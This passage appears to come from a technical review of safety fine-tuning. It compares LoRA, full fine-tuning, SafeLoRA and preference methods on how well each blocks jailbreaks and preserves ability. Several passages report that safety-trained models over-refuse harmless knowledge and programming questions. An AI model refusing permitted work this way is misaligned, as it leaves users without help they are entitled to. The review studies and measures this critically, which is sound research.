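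Full fine-tuning, run to the end, learns the new task perfectly but has a loss of at least $C$ on the old one. The old task's directions carry only noise in the new task's data, so training minimizes the loss by reducing their weights to zero, which erases what the model learned for the old task.

LoRA can't erase everything, because it can change only $r$ directions. If the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them and its signal is strong enough, training uses that many for the new task. It spends any that are left over on erasing the old task's strongest directions. The loss on the old task is then

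$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D} + \text{a small term}, \qquad D = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the strengths of the old task's directions, from strongest to weakest. $D$ is the old task's intrinsic dimension, and it is large when many directions contribute about equally. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, then $D = 11/9$, or about 1.2, and erasing the strongest direction loses 9/11 of the task. If 100 directions are equally strong, $D = 100$, and erasing one loses 1%.

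The researchers ran simulations with intrinsic dimensions of 1.2, 15.5 and 118.5. With one rank too many, the bound allows a loss of $0.83C$ at 1.2, $0.065C$ at 15.5 and $0.008C$ at 118.5. In the simulations, no rank gave a low loss on both tasks at dimension 1.2, a narrow range of ranks did at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5.

LoRA also fails when its rank $r$ is too low. If the new task has intrinsic dimension $D_{\text{new}}$, LoRA's loss on it is at least $C(1 - r/D_{\text{new}})$, so a rank-1 correction for a task of dimension 4 leaves a loss of at least $0.75C$. LoRA should therefore work best when safety is simple and the ability being preserved is complex.

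The theory plausibly explains the experiments, but the researchers never measured the intrinsic dimension of reasoning. They argue only that it is probably high because reasoning is so complex. The theory also assumes that the two tasks' signals are perpendicular, which is Young's 90-degree case. This leaves out any direct conflict between safety and ability, so all the loss in the theory comes from forgetting.

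The result for full fine-tuning also depends on training to convergence. In the paper's formula for gradient descent, the signal sets how fast the map learns the new task, and the noise sets how fast it forgets the old one. With a signal of 1, noise of 0.1 and a step size of 0.25, each step halves the remaining error on the new task and removes only 0.5% of the old map. After 10 steps, the map has learned the new task almost completely, and the loss on the old task has risen by about $0.002C$. After 1,000 steps, it has risen by $0.99C$. In this system, stopping early protects the old task about as well as limiting the rank does.

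### Chat models that do not reason at length

LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between utility and safety when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured its utility on three short language-understanding tests (COPA, MultiRC and CB). They suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, as their theory would require. However, the model was also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model, and the utility tests were different.

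Results on larger chat models count against this explanation. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA worked well on four such models. They trained the models on about 4,000 harmful requests covering 15 types of jailbreak, each paired with a safe response. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 general examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4.

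The table gives their results for supervised training on refusals. The Attacks column gives the percentage of WildJailbreak requests that got an unsafe answer, so lower is better. The other columns, where higher is better, measure conversation (MT-Bench, from 1 to 10), knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval).

| Model and training | Attacks | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
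|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
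| LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Full, safety data | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

When both methods use only safety data, full fine-tuning blocks more attacks and LoRA preserves more of the model's ability. For Llama, the share of attacks that succeed is only 0.4 percentage points higher with LoRA, a small increase given that the model still works. For Qwen, the share is 7.75 points higher with LoRA, but the model solves 49 more of the 500 mathematics problems.

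LoRA on safety data also blocks more attacks than full fine-tuning on mixed data for every model in the table, and it scores higher on MT-Bench. It scores lower on MMLU for Llama and Mistral. The results are similar for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. LoRA lets through 6.10% of attacks, compared with 14.50% for full fine-tuning on mixed data, and scores 71.0 on MATH-500, compared with 65.4, but its MMLU score is 1.4 points lower.

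### Forgetting and refusing

The models probably retain some of the ability that full fine-tuning seems to destroy. Llama scored 9.34 on MMLU, far below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so forgetting alone can't explain the score. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right option, so refusals were marked wrong. They inspected the outputs by hand and found that the models trained only on safety data often refused harmless instructions. Mistral's programming score barely changed even though its MMLU score fell from 56.81 to 6.25.

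Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed the same problem in their programming tests. The standard software for these tests starts each answer for the model with a sentence announcing a Python script, which makes a model write code when it would otherwise refuse. The researchers say the fully fine-tuned model would often have refused without that sentence. They removed it, so their programming scores count those refusals as failures. This is reasonable, since a refused user gets no code, but the scores combine over-refusal with lost ability.

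The models could also have learned to stop reasoning. Every thought in the training data was one sentence long, and a model that wrote equally short thoughts on AIME would attempt hard problems without working through them. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused mathematics problems or how long their reasoning was, so it can't show which happened.

Mixing in general data restored some scores but not others. Llama's MMLU score rose to 63.41, well above the original model's, which suggests that the general data taught it to give answers in the expected form. Qwen's mathematics score rose only from 60.4 to 61.4. Refusals are a less likely cause of this low score, because the mixed data contained three harmless instructions for every harmful one. The OpenOrca answers may have made Qwen worse at mathematics, and training a model on them alone would have tested this.

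Neither study measured over-refusal with XSTest or a similar test. This is a serious gap because both trained LoRA only on requests that the model should refuse, and high mathematics scores don't rule out over-refusal. WildJailbreak includes some benign prompts that look like attacks, but Mou and colleagues report no score for them.

### Fewer trained numbers or a smaller change

LoRA's advantage depends partly on where the correction is, not only on how many weights are trained, because corrections of the same size gave different results. The three matrices in each MLP layer of the 14B reasoning model have the same number of weights, yet training the up-projection gave a better trade-off than training either of the others. Training the middle 16 layers also worked better than training 16 early or 16 late ones, which fits earlier research that found directions related to refusal mostly in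 the middle layers.

LoRA doesn't necessarily change the weights less, either. Mou and colleagues measured the overall size of the weight changes in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in most layers LoRA's changes were larger than those from full fine-tuning, possibly because they trained LoRA with a learning rate ten times as high. For the same total size, LoRA's changes are also more concentrated, because they cover only a few directions. In the 14B reasoning model, full fine-tuning spread its changes over 40 to 100 effective directions in most layers, calculated with the same formula that defines $D$ above.

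Mou and colleagues used 400 benign and jailbreak prompts to compare each model's activations at the end of the prompt before and after training. LoRA generally changed these activations less than full fine-tuning did on benign prompts, and more on jailbreaks. This is the best evidence that LoRA's correction is selective, and it fits LoRA's smaller loss of ability, but it doesn't explain why the correction is selective.

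Their explanation is that LoRA makes its safety changes in directions perpendicular to those the model already uses. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight main input directions of the original weights with those of the change from fine-tuning. The largest cosine between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

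Chance alone would produce a value below 0.1. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of all the cosines in a model the size of Llama would be about 0.06. The high overlap for full fine-tuning is therefore the finding that needs explaining. Eight directions are also a tiny part of a matrix that can respond to thousands, so a change perpendicular to those eight can still interfere with the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested interference more directly by comparing updates for safety with updates for mathematics, and they found no separate safety directions.

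Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether reducing the overlap between LoRA's changes and the original weights helps preserve reasoning. In the 14B model, LoRA's changes overlapped slightly less than full fine-tuning's. Penalizing overlap during training made no clear difference. Removing the part of LoRA's changes that overlapped with the weights' 64 strongest directions, in both inputs and outputs, reduced safety until the researchers scaled up what was left. The best version beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, and did slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other. These gains are too small and inconsistent to show that overlap causes the loss of reasoning ability.

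### When the extra training has nothing to do with safety

If LoRA protects whatever a model learned earlier, it should also protect refusals when developers train a safe model on ordinary conversations. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, studied this reverse case. They compared four methods that train few numbers:

- LoRA, here at rank 4;
- IA³, which learns vectors that scale some of the model's activations up or down;
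- Prompt-Tuning, which learns a string of artificial tokens to place before every input;
- P-Tuning, a more elaborate version of Prompt-Tuning.

The experiments applied each method to Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, using harmless conversation data and up to six combinations of data, training method, learning rate and number of epochs. Each run had three repeats. The safety score is the percentage of 330 harmful requests that got a response Llama Guard 2 classified as safe. Before the extra training, this score was 93.94 for Llama, 92.12 for Gemma, 83.94 for Qwen and 55.15 for Mistral.

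Across the 235 models analysed, safety fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA³ tended to keep safety the same or raise it slightly, while the two methods based on artificial tokens tended to lower it. The standard deviation of the changes was 3.08 points for IA³ and 10.88 for P-Tuning. Among the starting models, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average, and Mistral's results varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.81.

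Prompt-Tuning disturbed safety more than IA³ did, even though it leaves every weight in the model unchanged. Twenty artificial tokens with 4,096 numbers each would come to 81,920 trained numbers. This is further evidence against judging the effect on safety by parameter count alone. The tokens may have a larger effect because they come before every request, harmful or not, and so can influence everything the model writes.

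The study didn't include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA is better. It also measures how much safety remains after harmless training, and a method could do well on that by changing the model very little. The researchers excluded 10 of the original 264 models because they failed to run properly and 19 more because their conversational quality had collapsed, so the figures cover only training runs that more or less worked.

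### Learning rates and training length

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though the two methods rarely work best at the same rate. Mou and colleagues used 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, after finding that too high a rate tends to make full fine-tuning destroy earlier abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate for full fine-tuning of the reasoning models was fifty times as high. This comparison is rough because the right rate depends on the model, the data and the batch size, but a poorly chosen learning rate could partly explain the safety tax in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments.

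LoRA also trained for longer, with 10 epochs against 5 for full fine-tuning. For the 7B and 8B models, its batches were half as large too, so by the published settings it made four times as many updates. For the 14B model it made twice as many. The extra updates may have helped LoRA match full fine-tuning on safety, but they can't easily explain why LoRA preserved more reasoning ability, since longer training on refusals would normally make a model forget more.

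Another possibility is that LoRA learns less from the same data, which would leave a model less safe but closer to its original ability. Mou and colleagues' results with DPO seem to fit this pattern. Both methods in the table used only safety data.

| Model | Attacks, full (%) | Attacks, LoRA (%) | MMLU, full | MMLU, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 29.40 | 69.98 | 70.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.45 | 11.15 | 11.83 | 54.40 |
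| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 40.00 | 0.16 | 55.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.05 | 17.40 | 68.79 | 75.25 |

The Mistral results are two extremes, so they are weak evidence about which method is better. Full fine-tuning produced a model that hardly ever answers an MMLU question correctly, and LoRA left most of the vulnerability in place. Each method has only one operating point per data set, and a full fine-tuning run that stopped earlier might have blocked as many attacks as LoRA with no greater loss of ability.

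The supervised results for reasoning models are harder to explain by undertraining alone, because LoRA reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning could have reached its maximum safety partway through the first epoch, then lost reasoning ability as training continued. The first checkpoint came at the end of that epoch, so the plots would miss earlier models that were equally safe but reasoned better. Saving checkpoints more often or lowering the learning rate would show whether this happened.

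Changing the rank can also change the strength of training. Both studies set $\alpha$ to 16. If they kept it there as the rank rose, the multiplier $\alpha/r$ fell from 16 at rank 1 to 4 at rank 4 and 0.8 at rank 20, so each direction in a high-rank correction had less effect on the model. Mou and colleagues found that very high ranks weakened the gain in safety and very low ranks reduced ability more. A falling multiplier would produce the same pattern even if rank itself made no difference.

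This may also be why the studies disagree about the best rank. Rank 1 was enough for the 14B reasoning model, while Mou and colleagues got their best results for Qwen2.5-14B at rank 16. Another reason, based on the theorem, may be that learning safe responses to 15 kinds of jailbreak takes more directions than learning one stock refusal. Plaut's experiments on agents used preference data and gave similar results at ranks 16 and 64.

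### Different data and different objectives

Mou and colleagues tested full fine-tuning with and without general data, but LoRA only without it. Their claim that LoRA needs no general data is well supported for the abilities they measured. They also claim that LoRA gives a better trade-off than full fine-tuning with carefully balanced data, but that comparison changes both the method and the data. LoRA with mixed data might have been better still, or it might have lost safety as full fine-tuning did.

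That loss was large. In a separate experiment, the researchers used full fine-tuning on 4,000 safety examples mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved more ability but reduced the gain in safety. Among the sources of general data, LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully written answers, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of ability, while OpenOrca gave the smallest of both. LIMA was also a tenth of the size of the other samples, so the LIMA runs had a much higher proportion of safety data.

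In another experiment, the researchers simulated a developer who keeps finding new attacks by adding the 15 jailbreak types in three rounds and training the model again after each. After the last round, the Llama model trained with LoRA let through 1.50% of attacks and scored 53.70 on MMLU, compared with 8.65% and 44.65 for full fine-tuning. But the LoRA model used supervised training on refusals, while the fully fine-tuned model used DPO. In the earlier tests, supervised training blocked more attacks than DPO with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, so at least some of the difference in safety probably comes from the training method.

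*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows how much the objective can matter when the set of trained weights stays the same. It introduced BFPO, one of the baselines in the experiments with preference vectors. In their own experiments, Zhang, Torr and colleagues trained only the second MLP matrix in each block of Mistral-7B and froze the rest. This is selective fine-tuning, which changes chosen weights directly instead of adding a low-rank correction.

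BFPO is a form of preference training in which each pair of answers gets a target:

$$t = \tfrac{3}{2}\,S_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{less}} - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$S_{\text{more}}$ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $S_{\text{less}}$ does the same for the less helpful answer. If both are safe, the target is 0.5, and training moderately favours the more helpful one. If only the more helpful answer is safe, the target is 1. If only the less helpful answer is safe, the target is −1, so training strongly favours it. If neither is safe, the target is −0.5, on the principle that the less helpful of two harmful answers is better.

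The table compares BFPO with other ways of training the same layers. Helpfulness is the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers to general instructions. Harmlessness is the percentage of harmless responses to prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. IPO is similar to DPO but uses a different loss function, and MORL is reinforcement learning with a ready-made reward model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness (%) |
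|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.15 | 89.76 |
| MORL | 10.83 | 64.88 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 |

DPO and IPO used the same data mixture and trained the same layers, yet their harmlessness differs by 50 points. BFPO dominates IPO and MORL, though its lead over IPO in helpfulness is tiny. BFPO normally takes equal numbers of helpfulness and safety examples at each step. In a version with the $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ removed from the target, Zhang and colleagues drew examples at random from the combined data instead, and helpfulness rose from 12.76 to 15.59 while harmlessness fell from 92.87% to 88.76%.

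## What a fair comparison should hold equal

Researchers comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning can use the same learning rate for both, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did, or a different one for each, as Mou and colleagues did. The fair choice depends on the question. A developer choosing a method wants to see each one at its best within the available money and time, while a scientist asking why LoRA loses less ability wants to change one factor, such as the rank, and keep the others fixed. One experiment can rarely do both, because settings that work well for one method often work poorly for the other.

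### Trainable parameters

Matching the number of trained parameters makes sense when a developer can store only a fixed number of them, say ten million, and wants to know where in the model to put them. But it favours methods designed to train few parameters. It also effectively excludes full fine-tuning, because freezing most of the weights to match LoRA's count would turn it into a different method.

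*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, provides good evidence on how much the number of trained parameters matters. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in every case. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and performed as well in the end.

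LoRA had to adapt all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and it needed enough parameters for the amount of data. With too few, it learned more slowly. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

A comparison with equal parameter counts can still be unfair. Researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, one at rank 256 on only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and one at rank 128 on only the MLP layers. Each version had about 250 million trainable parameters, but the MLP version learned better.

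Two methods can perform equally well without training the same number of parameters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning while training about 3 million parameters instead of 8 billion. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. If each attempt is marked only right or wrong, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters LoRA trains.

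These experiments measured how well models learned new tasks. They didn't measure harm or the loss of earlier abilities, so two methods that learn equally well could still have different side effects.

### Distance from the original model

Another option is to compare methods that have moved the model equally far from where it started. The usual measure of a change in behaviour is the KL divergence. For a prompt $x$, it is

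$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the new model's. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero.

Matching this distance shows which method gets more safety out of the same amount of change. It helps test whether one method preserves ability only because it changes the model less. It favours methods that reach their target with small changes, and reinforcement learning seems to be one of them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and smaller KL divergences than supervised fine-tuning.

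In their language models, the KL divergence on the new task's prompts accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment it accounted for 96%, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how much the weights had changed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost ability, which would account for about a quarter of the variation. The paper estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

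Equal distances can also hide a large difference in quality. Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, and that refusing and complying are the only possible answers. Two safety methods change these rates as follows:

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Benign requests refused (%) | KL, harmful | KL, benign | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 95 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |
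| Indiscriminate | 75 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Two safety methods can have the same average KL divergence from the original model even if one changes its responses mainly on harmful requests and the other mainly on benign ones. The first method is far better, because a safety method should change the model a lot on harmful requests. Researchers who use KL divergence to explain lost helpfulness should therefore report it separately for benign requests.

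Matching the size of the weight change is harder to justify. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning in most layers, yet preserved more ability. Limiting LoRA to the same size of change would have weakened it for no good reason. The measure also fails for filters and steering vectors, which can greatly change the answers users get without changing the weights.

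### Computing during and after training

With equal training compute, the comparison shows which method gives the better result for a fixed budget. It favours methods with cheap training steps, and LoRA's steps are cheaper. For a weight matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, full fine-tuning needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per piece of text, and LoRA at rank $R$ needs $2N^2 + 6NR$. The ratio is

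$$\frac{2N^2 + 6NR}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}.$$

If $N$ is 4,096, the ratio is 0.67 at rank 1 and 0.73 at rank 128. LoRA keeps its compute advantage up to a rank of about 683. For the same compute, low-rank LoRA can therefore make nearly 1.5 times as many passes through the data as full fine-tuning.

A fair comparison should give each method the same maximum compute budget without requiring it to use the full amount, because too many training passes on refusals can make a model less helpful. The budget should include failed runs, since a developer who tries 50 settings has used about 50 times as much compute as the final run alone.

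Compute per request matters more to a company that answers millions of requests. Requiring methods to use equal compute per request favours training, because a developer can add LoRA's correction to the original weights and serve the model at its original speed. The requirement also rules out nearly every filter and monitor, even one that would use less compute overall. Suppose safety training takes 300 hours on one graphics processor, while a monitor needs no training but adds half a second of processor time to each request. The monitor uses less total processor time until the model has answered 2.16 million requests.

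Cost per request can also be misleading. A LoRA correction kept separate from the weights adds a little work to each answer, but it lets one server hold corrections for many customers alongside a single copy of the model. A provider with many small customers may therefore save money by keeping the corrections separate, despite the extra work per answer.

### Learning rates and tuning effort

In tests on 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines estimated that LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. Early evidence suggests the ratio is about 15 for very short runs. If the best rates are ten times apart, any shared rate is at least three times too high for full fine-tuning or at least three times too low for LoRA.

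Using the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA doesn't hold anything meaningful constant for a scientist either. In full fine-tuning, the rate controls changes to $W$ directly. In LoRA, it controls changes to $A$ and $B$, and the effect on $W$ also depends on $\alpha$ and the starting size of $A$. With an idealised version of the Adam optimiser, dividing $\alpha$ by ten and multiplying the learning rate for $B$ by ten gives exactly the same training run.

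The problem also affects comparisons between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, which starts its correction from the strongest directions of the original weights. The table gives the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems, averaged over three training runs. Both methods used rank 128 and the same batch size.

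| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | **20.68** |
| 0.00063 | **20.46** | 19.11 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.6 points at the lowest of these learning rates and trails it by 4.3 at the highest. When each method uses its best rate, in bold, they differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. PiSSA seems to need smaller steps than LoRA because the loss curves about ten times more sharply around its starting point.

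After tuning, all the LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues tested scored within one or two points of ordinary LoRA in their main comparisons. Of the 64 earlier LoRA studies they examined, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that scores depend heavily on the learning rate. Ordinary LoRA averaged 55.23 on a set of language-understanding tests at the lowest rate and 79.66 at a rate of 0.0001, and only one variant clearly beat its best score. Both results concern accuracy on the new task, so they don't show that safety methods would also perform about equally after tuning.

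Harm scores depend on the learning rate. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without reducing utility. The paper used keywords to detect harm, which is a crude method. Still, if a new safety method were compared only with the untuned baseline, a drop from 16% to 5% would look impressive even though tuning alone achieves about the same.

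Researchers need to compare harm between models that do the new task about equally well. A low learning rate can make a model look safe because the model has hardly learned the task. *DataRx* (2026) found that higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the new task, and suggests that earlier studies with low rates may have underestimated the loss of safety.

Giving each method the same number of trials shows which one works best for a team with a fixed tuning budget. An equal number of trials favours methods with few settings, or with settings whose good values are already known. With 12 trials, a team can test 12 values of a method's one important setting, but if the method has three, the team can test combinations of only two or three values of each.

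Giving each method the same number of trials also doesn't help if the hyperparameter ranges are wrong. If Lee and colleagues had tried only their three lowest learning rates, PiSSA's best score would have been 15.56 and LoRA's 10.79. The same problem arose in Ma and colleagues' work on a safety method, where several baselines did nothing until the researchers retuned them.

### SafeLoRA and its data

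Giving every method the same data is the natural way to test which one learns most from it. This favours methods that need few examples or only one kind, as LoRA did when Mou and colleagues trained it without general data. It works less well when methods draw on different resources, as with SafeLoRA.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, wanted to let developers train a safe chat model on a new task without weakening its refusals. Their method works on each corrected layer after ordinary LoRA training has finished:

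1. Subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the chat model. The difference $V$ stands for what alignment changed.
2. Multiply LoRA's update $\Delta W$ by $C = VV^{\mathsf T}/\lVert V\rVert$, where $\lVert V\rVert$ is the overall size of $V$. This keeps mainly the part of the update that lies in directions that alignment changed strongly.
3. Compare the original and multiplied updates. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, use the multiplied one. Otherwise, keep the original.

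A higher threshold $\tau$ alters more layers, so $\tau$ controls the method's strength. In the paper's sweep, altering more layers tended to reduce both harm and task performance.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after two kinds of training. The first used 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and the second used about 50,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. GPT-4 rated harm from 1 to 5, where lower is better. SafeInstr adds safe answers to the training data, and BEA adds examples that tie safe behaviour to a secret phrase, which the developer then includes in every prompt.

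| Method | Summary quality (%) | Harm | MT-Bench after Alpaca | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 50.66 | 2.63 | 5.06 | 2.25 |
| SafeInstr | 50.21 | 1.32 | 5.64 | 2.04 |
| BEA | 49.89 | 1.48 | 5.37 | 2.56 |
| SafeLoRA | 49.79 | 1.30 | 5.62 | 1.09 |

SafeLoRA and SafeInstr are nearly tied on summaries. SafeLoRA is much safer on Alpaca, but the baselines, SafeInstr and BEA, had little chance of matching it. According to the published settings, each received ten safety examples in every experiment. That number equals 10% of the 100 harmful examples but only 0.02% of the Alpaca data. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which SafeInstr used 3%, which would have been about 1,500 examples for Alpaca, and acknowledge that both baselines need enough examples to work.

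SafeLoRA used no extra examples, but it used the base model's weights. It subtracts them from the chat model's weights, and the difference captures the effect of all of Meta's alignment training. A developer with both sets of weights and no safety data has good reason to prefer SafeLoRA. This experiment doesn't show which method would be better for a developer who has 1,500 good safety examples.

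In another test, Hsu and colleagues trained the model on harmful examples alone and used SafeLoRA to alter every LoRA layer. The resulting model scored 1.055 for harm and 6.34 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the untouched chat model (1.058 and 6.31), so SafeLoRA may have cancelled most of the update. Because $C$ can shrink an update as well as change its direction, a useful control would shrink ordinary LoRA's update by the same amount. This control is more important because Ponkshe and colleagues found that filtering updates with a similar difference between aligned and base weights worked no better than filtering with random directions.

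### Choosing models by how well they do the task

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retested SafeLoRA. They argue that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would choose those that give the best task performance. They trained two Llama and two Qwen chat models on four tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics, science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ).

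For each model and task, training with two ranks and two choices of layers, and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs, gave 20 checkpoints. The comparison uses the most accurate one for LoRA and the most accurate one for SafeLoRA. Harm is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe across 1,840 harmful prompts.

| Task and model | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harm | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA harm |
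|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 35.78 | 11.23 | 32.68 | 7.23 |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 68.46 | 6.93 | 67.78 | 3.18 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 4B | 72.78 | 8.46 | 79.08 | 6.94 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 8B | 76.80 | 7.03 | 81.58 | 5.86 |
| Science, Llama 1B | 55.40 | 10.76 | 47.40 | 8.27 |
| Science, Llama 8B | 74.07 | 3.62 | 69.93 | 6.72 |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 75.27 | 14.15 | 76.80 | 8.31 |
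| Science, Qwen 8B | 77.73 | 5.71 | 75.93 | 9.74 |

SafeLoRA's effect on safety and accuracy varies by model and by case. It makes the Llama models safer but less accurate in three of the four cases, and worsens both measures in the other. With Qwen, it improves both in three cases and worsens both in the fourth.

The researchers report that SafeLoRA consistently made the Llama models safer and less accurate. That holds for every task when they select SafeLoRA's checkpoint for lowest harm, as they did in one comparison. But they didn't select ordinary LoRA's checkpoint the same way, so that comparison gives SafeLoRA an advantage on safety. Selecting for safety alone can also sacrifice a lot of accuracy. For Llama 8B on mathematics, SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint had 2.50% harm and 49.73% accuracy, while its most accurate one had 3.18% harm and 67.78% accuracy. That difference in harm is within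 sampling error.

SafeLoRA looked better in 2024 partly because it had more damage to repair. Hsu and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the summary data, and ordinary LoRA raised the harm score from 1.06 to 2.63. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only harmless data, and training Llama 8B on science with LoRA reduced its harm from 5.11% to 3.62%, which left little for SafeLoRA to improve.

The 2026 study didn't tune the learning rate either, but fixed it at 0.0002. If that was too high for Qwen, shrinking the updates could have improved both accuracy and safety, which would explain some of the odd results. A lower learning rate might then have done as well without SafeLoRA, but the study didn't test this.

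The other two tasks, ARC and BoolQ, teach a model to answer with a single letter or word, and the Qwen models in particular then often answered harmful requests the same way. When one model replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, Llama Guard 3 classified the answer as unsafe. After ARC training with LoRA, Qwen 4B had a measured harm rate of 48.74%, compared with 5.75% for SafeLoRA. Much of that gap probably comes from SafeLoRA's more readable answers. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, alongside harm scores, because high values can reveal broken text.

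### A workable protocol

A developer's comparison of safety methods could follow these steps:

1. Before training, choose the tests, the judges, one or more limits on harm, and the largest increase in harm that counts as negligible.
2. Give each method the same number of training runs or the same total compute, and say which. Search a separate range of learning rates for each method, and extend the range if the best value is at its edge.
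3. Vary each method's strength, such as the weight on safety, SafeLoRA's threshold or the number of training steps.
4. Choose settings on validation prompts. For each harm limit, take the most useful setting that meets it.
5. Run the chosen settings on new test prompts, the same ones for every method, and read a sample of the answers to check for broken text.
6. Compare usefulness at matched harm, with intervals for both differences, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
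7. Next to the plot, list trained parameters, data, training compute including the search, and running cost.

*RL's Razor* comes close to the second and third steps. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings for both, then compared the two methods' Pareto fronts.

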